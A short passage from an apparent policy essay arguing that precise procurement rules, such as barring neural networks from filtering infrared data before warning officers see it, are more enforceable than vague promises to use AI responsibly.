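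These effects depend on precise wording even without foreign inspections. A contracting officer can apply a rule that no neural network may filter infrared data before warning officers see the data, but could approve almost any contract under a promise to integrate AI responsibly.
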